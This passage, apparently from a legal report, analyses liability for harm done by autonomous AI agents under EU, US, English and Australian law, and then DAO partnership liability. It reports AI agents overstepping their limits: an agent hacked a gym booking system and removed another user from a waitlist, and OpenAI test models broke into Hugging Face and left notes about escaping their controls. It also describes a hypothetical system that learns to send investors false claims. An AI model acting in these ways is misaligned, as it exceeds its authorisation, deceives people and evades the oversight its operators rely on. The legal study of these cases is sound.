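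Article 2 protects volunteers instead, by exempting free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Charging for the software makes the supply commercial, and so does asking for personal data in exchange, unless the data are used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The hobbyist in version A would be exempt if the bot is open source, and probably would not be liable even if it isn't, since a hobby is not a commercial activity. A company that builds free code into its own commercial product is liable for defects in that code, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.

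### Which victims and losses count

These rules would not help the company in the running case. Article 5 gives only natural persons (human beings) a right to compensation, and Article 6 excludes data used for professional purposes. A private person whose family photographs disappeared could have a claim. The table assumes that the business in version B is the bot's manufacturer, that the bot is defective and that the Directive applies to it.

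| What the bot destroys | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A company's customer database | No | The victim is not a human being, and the data are professional |
| A freelance photographer's client files | No | The data are professional |
| Files someone uses for both work and home | Probably not | A recital excludes data with any professional use |
| A laptop someone uses for both work and home | Yes | The Directive excludes physical property only if its use is exclusively professional |
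| Family photographs with no backup | Yes | The data are private |
| Family photographs with a free backup | Probably not | Restoring them costs nothing |

The owner of the photographs might still receive very little. They could claim the cost of recovering the files, perhaps €900 for a specialist firm. If the photographs could not be recovered, they would have almost no market value, and compensation for distress would depend on national law. The 1985 rules excluded property damage below €500, but the new Directive has no minimum, so a small claim is possible. The business might argue that the owner was partly at fault for not keeping a backup.

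Some victims of software agents lose neither property nor data. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian user who asked a software agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. If this had happened in the EU, that person would have had no claim under the Directive, because Article 6 does not cover inconvenience or purely financial loss.

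The Directive leaves other national claims intact, so the company could still sue for negligence in a member state. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it. English law would not give the company a better product claim. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the 1985 directive, covers "goods" without mentioning standalone software and applies only to property intended for private use.

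### *Garcia* and the cases that followed

Claimants in the United States have no comparable statute and are asking judges to apply the older rules to AI. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company argued strict liability did not apply because the chatbot was software and not a tangible good.

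In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) allowed Garcia's product liability claims to proceed. Garcia objected to what the app's characters had said about sex and suicide, but she also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and had no way to exclude indecent content. The court treated the app as a product to the extent that her claims arose from such design defects rather than from ideas expressed in the app. It drew on an earlier Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver sued Lyft, claiming that its app had distracted the driver. The ideas in the app were irrelevant to that claim.

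This distinction is easier to make for a program that deletes data than for a chatbot. A deletion does not express anything, so a defendant could hardly argue that the company suing was really objecting to ideas. A free-speech defence would be weaker for the same reason. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, but the court was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

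The ruling also affects companies that supply AI models. Garcia sued Google as the maker of a component. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida said that the app's use of technology similar to Google's published work would not make Google a supplier. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, provided essential computing power and played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. Those allegations were enough for the claim to continue. A company that sells standard access to a model could argue that it had much less to do with the finished product.

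*Garcia* is only weak support for later claimants, because the court had to assume her allegations were true. It refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025. In January 2026, before any jury had decided whether the app was defective, the companies agreed in principle to settle this and several related lawsuits. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or seek to reopen it.

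The argument has since moved to ChatGPT. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". OpenAI's filings still call ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review. Swift's (2026) *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* reports that by July, the claimants' lawyers expected about two dozen lawsuits to become 50 or more. In response to three lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible was still an open question on December 1, 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

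Most of these cases concern conversations, but a few of the newer complaints also cover software agents. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen lawsuits filed over two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states are concerned about "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes, and they cite what OpenAI has admitted about the Hugging Face attack. Iowa makes a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and they could win on that accusation without a court deciding whether a software agent is a product.

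Claimants may also find negligence easier. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues for treating such features as products but concedes that the court was unwilling to do so. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. He may be right in general, but *Garcia* suggests that some judges will apply strict liability to particular design choices.

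### The AI LEAD Act

A bill in the U.S. Senate would remove the doubt about whether AI is a product. The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, S. 2937, would classify AI systems as products and allow victims to sue in federal court. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on September 29, 2025.

It would cover far more people than the EU Directive. A "developer" is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system, even for personal use. That would include the hobbyist in version A and perhaps every contributor whose code the bot merged. The definition of an AI system extends to any "algorithmic or computational methods" that affect actions or decisions, so it is broad enough to include a bot that only counts votes and merges the winner.

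According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, developers would be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous product even if they had taken "all possible care" and had no contract with the user. A claimant could also win a design-defect claim without identifying the specific defect, if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of other causes. Anat Lior, another law professor in the Axios article, thinks courts can already reason this way in negligence cases. She says that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the underlying data.

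An exception for harm from a substantial modification could matter a lot for a program that modifies itself. If each major merge counts as one, the original developer might escape liability. A court would then have to decide whether the contributor, the voters or the operator had modified the bot. The EU Directive deals with this better, because a manufacturer who consents to a change remains liable for its effects.

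Under Durbin and Hawley's bill, an operator could be held liable in place of a developer who is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then seek reimbursement from that developer. This would help a victim who knew who was running a program but not who had written it. The company in the running case might have trouble using the bill. One section is titled "Developer Liability for Harm to Business or Consumer", but the list of who may sue includes only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. The company might have to persuade an attorney general to bring the case.

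The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025. That December, President Trump issued an executive order favouring a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy, and Leake & Andersson thought it unclear whether the administration would support the bill. It had apparently not become law by August 2026, when Axios described the Take It Down Act, which concerns non-consensual intimate images, as the main federal AI statute so far. If Congress passes the bill as introduced, it will apply to lawsuits filed afterwards, even if the harm happened earlier. Victims would have four years to sue from the time they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.

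## Crimes and other wrongs that require intent

A prosecutor usually has to prove what someone was thinking, and so does a claimant who sues for certain civil wrongs, such as fraud. A claim over a defective product requires no such proof. When an autonomous program causes harm, a guilty state of mind is often the hardest element to prove, because courts look for knowledge or purpose in a person. In the running case, no one may have known about the deletion until it had happened.

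### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

A person intends a result if they act in order to bring it about. English courts also let a jury find intent if the person knew that the result was virtually certain. Someone who blows up an aircraft to collect the insurance on its cargo may not want the passengers to die, but a jury could find that the person intended to kill them.

Knowledge means being aware of a fact, such as that a statement is false. Recklessness usually means being aware of a risk and unreasonably deciding to take it. A negligent person may never have thought of the risk, although a reasonable person would have.

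The hobbyist in version A could have had any of these states of mind. If they told the bot to delete the database, they intended the deletion. If they read the change that caused the deletion, saw that it might wipe other people's data and let the bot merge it anyway, they were reckless. If they never looked at the change, they may have been careless, which can support a claim for compensation but is rarely enough for a serious crime.

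The same distinction matters in some civil cases. Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada because the airline had not taken reasonable care over its chatbot's answers. To prove fraud, he would have had to show that someone at the airline knew the answer was false or did not care whether it was true. The Law Commission gives another example, a claim against someone who receives trust property, where the claimant must show that the recipient knew the property came from a breach of trust.

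Under the instrument rule, a court can treat the bot's command as the hobbyist's act and still find that the hobbyist did not intend it, just as someone can fire a gun they believe to be empty without meaning to shoot anyone. The Law Commission says the question is whether the relevant person had the required knowledge, so a prosecutor cannot rely on what the program "knew". A plan in the bot's log to delete the database would help to explain the deletion, but it would count against the hobbyist only if they had read it or deliberately avoided reading it.

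American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Under this rule, an operator who suspects that a program is breaking into other people's computers, and switches off its log to avoid finding out, could be treated as knowing about the break-ins. Merely neglecting to read the log probably would not be enough.

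### How a company comes to know something

A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute to it the intent of the people who work for it. American federal courts do this by applying *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), the principle behind vicarious liability in civil cases. Under this rule, a company is guilty if an employee, even a junior one, commits a crime while doing their job and at least partly to benefit the company. In *New York Central v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway company whose employee had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers.

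Sometimes no single employee knows enough to be guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not report the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, so if a teller knew about the withdrawals and a colleague knew about the reporting rule, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved this approach but also required evidence that the bank had broken the rule wilfully.

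Other judges have been more cautious. In *United States v. Science Applications* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let a jury add together what different employees innocently knew to find that their company had knowingly made false claims.

English law started from a narrower rule, the identification principle, under which a company has the state of mind of the few people who are its "directing mind and will", usually its directors. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a Tesco store charged more for washing powder than its posters advertised because the store manager had failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords held that a store manager was too junior for his failure to count as Tesco's. The principle made large companies harder to convict than small ones, where the owner often makes the decisions and does the work.

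The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act widened the rule in December 2023. A company is now also guilty of an economic offence, such as fraud, if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. The government's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 proposed extending this to every offence. Since September 2025, a large organisation can also be guilty of failing to prevent fraud if an employee or other associate commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent it.

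These reforms help prosecutors who know that someone in a company was guilty but cannot show that the person was senior enough to make the company liable. They do little if no one was guilty. A court cannot attribute a senior manager's knowledge to the company if the manager had none, and a software agent is not an associate who can commit fraud. Even the American method of adding up employees' knowledge does not help if no employee knew anything.

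It could still work against a company whose staff each knew part of a danger. Suppose, in version B, one engineer knew the bot could reach other companies' servers, a second knew it often ignored restrictions, and a third knew no one was monitoring it at night. A prosecutor could argue that the company as a whole was aware of the risk. The cautious judges would probably object that recklessness requires someone to have recognised the danger, and that none of the engineers may have done so.

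### False statements to investors

The Law Commission gives an example based on section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, which makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement to persuade someone to enter into certain financial agreements. In the example, a company uses an AI system to handle all its communication with investors. The system learns that investors are more likely to sign if it makes false claims about the company's products, and it starts sending them. No employee writes, checks or knows about the messages.

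Assuming that the company "made" the statements, the prosecution could try to prove the company's state of mind in two ways. It could try to show that the company knew a statement was false, which would be difficult because nobody read the statements before the system sent them. Or it could try to show that the company was aware of a risk of false statements and unreasonably took that risk. The Law Commission thinks this may also be difficult, because the company might not have foreseen the risk or might have considered it very unlikely. Whether the risk was unreasonable would depend partly on how the company developed, trained and deployed the system. If the prosecution failed on both points, no one would have committed the crime, even though investors had signed agreements because of false statements.

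Recklessness may be easier to prove than knowledge. By 2026, a financial company could hardly claim not to know that AI systems make things up. Suppose its own tests showed that 1% of messages contained a false claim, and it then sent 10,000 messages. A manager who had read the test results would expect about 100 false claims, without knowing which messages contained them. That expectation is good evidence of recklessness, though it probably doesn't amount to knowing that any particular statement was false.

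If a crime depends on what people were aware of, a company that tests its program creates evidence against itself, and one that never ran the tests would be in a better position. Wilful blindness covers only some companies that skip tests, since a company may do so to save money without suspecting anything. Judging the program's conduct by Ayres and Balkin's objective standard would remove this advantage, but it would also allow the state to punish people who had not realised they were doing anything wrong.

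Investors could sue for their money without waiting for a conviction. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, someone who enters into a contract because of the other side's false statement can usually claim damages, unless the other side proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A company that let a program write to its investors unchecked would struggle to prove this, so the gap in this example is mainly in the criminal law.

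### The Random Darknet Shopper

A Swiss art project tested some of these questions in 2014. Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, of the group !Mediengruppe Bitnik, wrote a bot called the Random Darknet Shopper and gave it $100 a week in bitcoin. Each week the bot bought a random item from a darknet market, a hidden website where many goods are illegal, and had it sent to an exhibition in Switzerland. The deliveries included ten ecstasy pills and a false Hungarian passport, according to Splinter's *Robots are starting to break the law*.

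Smoljo told the Guardian that the artists owned the drugs and were "responsible for everything the bot does, as we executed the code". He also argued that the Swiss constitution protected art in the public interest. Techdirt's *Autonomous Bot Seized For Illegal Purchases* reports that Britain's National Crime Agency called the question of criminal guilt "very unusual" and said the answer would depend on the case.

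On January 12, 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the public prosecutor of St. Gallen seized the work. The artists thought the purpose was to destroy the drugs before they could endanger anyone. That April they announced that the prosecutor had dropped the case and returned everything except the ecstasy. They said the prosecutor accepted that possessing the drugs was a reasonable way to provoke public debate. The decision therefore rested on the value of the art and did not settle whether someone commits a crime when their bot buys drugs at random.

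Ryan Calo considered how American law would treat a similar purchase. If a statute prohibited *knowingly* buying drugs, the artists could argue that they did not break it, because they did not know what the bot would buy. If it prohibited *recklessly* buying drugs, they might well be guilty, because they had released the bot where they could be "substantially certain" that something unlawful would happen. Calo also suspected that they wanted illegal goods, to make the exhibition more exciting. He said that wanting a bad outcome is not a crime, but that leaving the bot on the market until it bought contraband "seems hard to distinguish from intent".

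His argument may be stronger than he suggested, since being substantially certain of a result is closer to knowledge than to recklessness. The artists said that the bot had bought 12 items. If only a quarter of the listings had been illegal, the chance that all 12 purchases were legal would have been about 3% (0.75^12). The artists could therefore have been about 97% sure that the bot would buy something illegal, although they could not have known what or when. On an ordinary shopping site where one listing in 10,000 was illegal, the chance of an illegal purchase would have been about 0.1%. Whether running the same code is evidence of recklessness could therefore depend on the share of a site's listings that are illegal.

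A commenter on Techdirt pointed out that the artists had kept the drugs after they arrived. They might be guilty of possessing ecstasy even if they were innocent of buying it, because by then they knew what it was. A prosecutor can often prove a guilty mind most easily from what the operator chose to do after the program acted, because an operator who knew nothing at the time will usually find out soon afterwards. The operator of MJ Rathbun left the program running after the attack on Shambaugh, and so could not claim ignorance about anything similar it did during that time.

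### Hacking that no one intended

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking statute that Amazon used against Perplexity, dates from 1986. Congress wrote it for people who break into computers, and its main offences require intent or knowledge at some point. The offences of damaging a computer differ mostly in what the prosecution must prove about the damage:

| What the defendant did | State of mind about the access or command | State of mind about the damage |
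|---|---|---|
| Sent code or a command that damaged a computer | Knowledge | Intent |
| Accessed a computer without authorisation and damaged it | Intent | Recklessness |
| Accessed a computer without authorisation and caused damage and loss | Intent | None |

Deleting a database counts as damage because the Act defines damage to include making data unavailable. A contributor who hid a destructive command in the fatal change knowingly sent code and intended the damage, so they could be guilty of the first offence. If the bot's model generated the command, it is hard to find anyone guilty of any of the three offences. Even the third, which requires no particular state of mind about the damage, requires intentional access.

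This requirement is easier to meet if a person releases a program in order to break in. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. He did not mean it to do any harm, but it spread much faster than he expected and crashed computers at universities and military sites. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld his conviction under an earlier version of the Act. The prosecution had to prove that he intended to access the computers without authorisation, but not that he intended to damage them, so losing control of the program was no defence. The hobbyist in version A, unlike Morris, never meant the bot to enter anyone else's computer.

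*Amazon v. Perplexity* does not fill the gap either, because the users in that case asked the assistant to shop on Amazon. If a user's assistant breaks into a site the user never mentioned, a court could find that the user accessed the site, but it would be hard to find that they did so intentionally.

The Act also lets victims sue if they meet certain conditions, such as a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. The company's $400,000 loss would meet that condition. But the company would have to prove the same state of mind that a prosecutor would have to prove, and the Act rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software. The company would be better off with an ordinary negligence claim, despite the problems with lost data.

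In the Australian gym case, an AI company employee named Andrew told OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude model, to get him into a popular morning class. *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the program exploited a flaw in the booking software to reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another person from a waiting list. Andrew had not asked it to do either. The incident closely resembles the hypothetical about Alice in the Singapore paper.

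Australia's federal Criminal Code makes it an offence to access or modify restricted data without authorisation, but only if the person intends to do it and knows that it is unauthorised. Andrew intended to get a place in a class, and asking a program to book one does not show an intention to tamper with the waiting list. He therefore probably committed no offence when the program tampered with it. England's Computer Misuse Act 1990 would probably lead to the same result, because its main offences require the person to know that the access or act is unauthorised. If Andrew had learned what the program had done and sent it to book another class without new restrictions, a prosecutor would have a much better case.

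### OpenAI and the attorneys general

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems although no one had told them to, according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If an employee had done this deliberately, prosecutors could have charged the employee and perhaps the company. But a hacking charge requires intent, so it is hard to bring when no human meant to break in.

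Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks a software agent might do something that the state could prosecute if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable" (quoted from a Bloomberg report in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This seems right for criminal liability in many cases, but it is too pessimistic as a general rule for civil liability, because a victim can win a negligence claim without proving intent. Weil may have meant only that some cases would leave no one liable.

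Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that hacking statutes might not reach some of these cases, because they require proof of intent and legislators wrote them with people in mind, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But he thought state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could be used against AI companies in civil courts. He also encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

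Prosecutors can still investigate what the people at a company knew. In early August, 15 Republican state attorneys general told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to preserve records of the incident (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). The request covered notes an agent had left for itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). According to Axios, the request might point to scrutiny under consumer protection, privacy or computer crime laws.

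A request to preserve documents matters a great deal in a case about states of mind, although it is not an accusation, because test results, alerts and messages between staff may be the only evidence of who recognised a danger and when. The agent's notes could not show that OpenAI intended anything, but they could become important if an employee had read them before the attack and let the test continue. The request also makes it harder to explain any later deletion as routine. In the matplotlib dispute, by contrast, the operator deleted the machine that might have held evidence of their instructions.

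Later in August, Alabama issued a subpoena, an order to hand over evidence (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). By early November, a year after approving OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, Delaware had opened an investigation (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

California went further and filed a civil suit on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and neither claim requires proof that anyone wanted the models to attack Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

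The California Attorney General alleges in the complaint that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had already escaped. Employees who saw the signs and ignored them may have been reckless, while those who missed them were at most negligent. The state does not need to choose between the two in this case, but a prosecutor who had to prove recklessness would need evidence that employees saw the signs.

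The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Each incident makes it harder for the company to claim that it didn't know of the risk in the next test, though knowing of a risk is not the same as intending to hack anyone. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the incident. These steps may help to show that the company now takes reasonable care. But if the whole industry knows about the problem, a developer will struggle to argue that no one could have foreseen it.

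### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act by October 1, 2026 (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking statute, to make both operators and developers liable in criminal and civil cases. Prosecutors and victims would not need to find a human who intended the break-in.

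According to 葉 (2026) in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a news report from Taiwan, the bill has separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if they knew that their software agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if they knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards against it in place. The bill would also let the US and state attorneys general act against operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences under the Act.

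Before introducing the bill, Hawley described the two tests as reckless deployment by users and reckless design by AI firms, according to Roll Call. His description fits the operator's test better than the developer's. Taken literally, the operator's test is strange because a program cannot be reckless in the usual sense of being aware of a risk and taking it anyway. A court would probably ask whether the operator knew how dangerous the program was and ran it regardless.

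The developer's test is closer to negligence than to recklessness, because "should have known" covers people who never thought about the danger. That standard is normal in civil cases but unusual for serious crimes. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction for making threats because it rested on what a reasonable person would have understood, and the statute did not say that this was enough. Congress can require less than knowledge if it says so clearly. In *United States v. Park* (1975), for example, the Court upheld a supermarket president's conviction over rats in a company warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning. He was fined only $250, whereas Murphy has said that executives could go to prison if their products cause damage.

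Most cases would depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable, which lawyers would argue about much as they do in negligence cases. The developer's knowledge of the program's abilities would rarely decide a case, because any model that is good at writing software can probably help to break into it, and its developer should know that. The argument over safeguards would be harder for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. 葉 notes that users can remove the safety limits from these models, and a developer who included good safeguards might have no way to stop a stranger from doing so.

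Other objections are to new legislation in general more than to this bill. At the hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". This is a weak argument against the bill, because the current hacking statute makes creators liable only if someone had the required intent or knowledge.

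Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing, even if its program broke into a hospital's computers. Ohm's proposal for strict liability would cover that case, as would the CLAIM Act, a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan. The Hawley–Murphy bill is also limited to hacking, so it would not help investors who received false statements or settle who is guilty when a bot buys drugs.

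The bill would still change the result in several of the cases above. In the gym case, an equivalent Australian law would probably not apply to Andrew, who had no reason to expect a break-in, but it would require a court to examine the safeguards in OpenClaw and Claude. OpenAI both developed and operated the models that attacked Hugging Face, so if the bill had been in force, prosecutors could have used either test and would not have had to show that an employee meant to break in.

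In version B, the company that lost its database could use the developer's test if the business had built the bot itself. The company would have to show that the business should have known the bot could damage other people's systems and had not taken reasonable precautions. If the business had only run someone else's bot, the company would have to show that the business actually knew of the danger, which would again mean finding an employee who had seen it before the night of the deletion.

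## Programs run by a group with no company behind it

In version C of the running case, 50 volunteers supply the servers, a shared cryptocurrency wallet pays for them, and no one has registered a company. Having no company to sue can put the people involved at greater personal risk. People who run a business together without forming a company may be partners, and a partner can lose their own savings to pay what the business owes, while a company's owners usually lose only what they put into it.

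### Partnerships that no one meant to form

Under California's Corporations Code, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". England's Partnership Act 1890 has a similar test, and neither law requires a signed agreement. In *Holmes v. Lerner* (1999), a California court upheld a jury's finding that two friends who had started the nail polish business that became Urban Decay were partners, even though they had not agreed how to divide the profits.

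To decide whether a group is a partnership, courts mainly ask whether each person had a right to take part in running the business. Sharing profits is strong evidence but not essential, and contributing money or work also counts. Partners are jointly and severally liable for what the partnership owes, so a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them.

The company that lost its database would still have to prove that someone in the partnership did something wrong. But a partnership is generally liable for a wrong that a partner commits in the ordinary course of its business. If a contributor to the bot was a partner and carelessly wrote the change that caused the loss, the other partners could owe the $400,000 even if they had never seen the code.

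A group can also be an unincorporated association. *In the Matter of bZeroX, LLC; Tom Bean; and Kyle Kistner*, a 2022 order from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures markets, defines this as "a voluntary group of persons, without a charter", who join by mutual consent to pursue a common objective. A chess club is a typical example. The members' liability depends more on whether the association exists to make a profit than on what it calls itself. If it does exist for profit, its members are liable in the same way as partners. If it does not, agency law applies, and a member is generally liable only for what they did or authorised.

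### Suing a group with no address

American courts have applied these rules to decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). Members of a DAO pool money and make decisions by voting, and code records the votes on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. Members usually vote with tokens that anyone can buy, and more tokens mean more votes.

The first major case concerned the bZx Protocol, software that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran it through a company, bZeroX, until August 2021, when they handed control to the holders of a token called BZRX. Kistner told users that the founders could do nothing when regulators asked the project to comply, because "we've given it all to the community". The token holders' group later renamed itself Ooki DAO.

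On September 22, 2022, the CFTC settled with bZeroX and the two founders for $250,000 and sued Ooki DAO, accusing it of running an unregistered trading platform and failing to check its customers' identities. A lawsuit normally begins when the claimant delivers the papers to the defendant, but Ooki DAO had no office and no officers. In its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Alternative Service*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the CFTC send the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and post a notice in its online forum.

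Four outside parties objected that this way of serving the DAO was unfair to the token holders. According to Willkie's *CFTC Brings First-of-Its-Kind Lawsuit Against a Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (2023), Judge William Orrick agreed that the DAO knew about the case but told the CFTC to serve at least one token holder as well. The CFTC served the founders, and on December 20 the judge ruled that it did not have to serve the other holders individually, as DWT's *Court Rules Digital Asset DAOs Can Be Sued by the CFTC* (2023) reports. A later claimant used the same method against another group, Lido DAO, posting a *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint* on its forum.

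No one appeared in court for Ooki DAO. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* explained that anyone who defended the DAO might identify themselves as a member and become personally liable. In his *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (June 2023), Orrick imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and ordered the website to shut down. McGinley (2023) adds in *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* that the order extends to companies that host the site or register its web address.

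CFTC v. Ooki DAO shows that a claimant can sue a DAO and win, but it is weaker authority on who must pay. Because the DAO did not appear in court, the judge had to treat the CFTC's well-pleaded facts as true. He also imposed the penalty on the DAO itself, and the CFTC did not ask him to make individual token holders pay it.

### Who counts as a member

In its settlement with the founders, the CFTC treated anyone who had voted with their tokens as a member of the association. One of its commissioners objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions* (Mersinger, 2022). Mersinger imagines two token holders and a single vote on a proposal unrelated to trading rules. Only the one who votes becomes liable for the DAO's violations. Even someone who votes to make the DAO obey the law would become liable. This objection is serious because the CFTC's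 approach gives careful members a reason not to vote.

Users of the bZx Protocol argued for a wider definition. In November 2021, a hacker sent one of its developers a Word document containing malware and obtained the keys to funds on two of the three blockchains the protocol used. The hacker took about $55 million. The DAO approved a compensation plan, but the users alleged that full repayment would take thousands of years. Nineteen of them, who had together lost $1.7 million, sued for negligence.

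In March 2023, the US District Court for the Southern District of California let much of *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023) go ahead. Judge Larry Burns found it plausible that the DAO was a partnership, because token holders could propose and vote on decisions and vote to pay themselves from its funds. He reasoned that anyone holding a BZRX token was a partner. Kistner and two investment firms stayed in the case, but Burns dismissed the claims against bZeroX and a related company because the users had not alleged facts showing that either held tokens. Frankel (2023) points out in *Crypto collective token holders must face users' claims under California law* that this exposed everyone who could have voted at the time of the hack to possible liability, whether or not they did vote.

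Burns also found that the DAO owed its users a duty of care, partly because they had deposited money after the protocol's creators told them not to worry about hackers. The company in version C would find it harder to show that it was owed such a duty, because it had no prior dealings with the bot.

The third case led to a narrower definition. Lido DAO pools people's cryptocurrency, uses it to help verify transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, and keeps 5% of the rewards, or roughly $50 million a year. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's tokens in 2023, sold them at a loss, and sued the DAO and four investment firms for selling unregistered securities. A company called Dolphin CL appeared in court and argued that no one could sue Lido because it was only software that anyone could copy and run.

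In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument. Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that Samuels was suing the people who operated one particular copy, and that software does not hire more than 70 employees or keep a treasury. By the same reasoning, the company with the deleted database would sue the people running the copy of the open-source bot that deleted it, however many other copies existed.

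Samuels limited his claim of partnership to token holders who could take a meaningful part in running the business. Chhabria found it plausible that three of the four firms were partners. Paradigm had bought 10% of the tokens and reportedly guided Lido's development, Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million and announced that it would take part in governance, and Dragonfly had used its tokens to vote for selling more tokens to itself. He dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because Samuels had alleged little more than that it bought tokens.

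The three definitions would lead to different results for the same people:

| Person | Voters are members (CFTC) | Token holders are partners (*Sarcuni*) | Active participants are partners (*Samuels*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small holder who never votes | No | Yes | No |
| Small holder who votes against the harmful proposal | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Large investor who helps to run the project | Yes, if it votes | Yes | Yes |
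| Contributor with no tokens | No | No | Unclear |

The definition in *Samuels* seems the fairest, because it connects liability to influence. But Chhabria left open whether the evidence would show a smaller partnership, perhaps only the founders, or a larger one that included every holder, so small voters cannot yet be sure that they are safe from liability. Buying tokens was not enough to keep Robot Ventures in the case, so a lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz overstated the ruling when he said on X, according to DL News, that even posting in a forum could now make someone liable.

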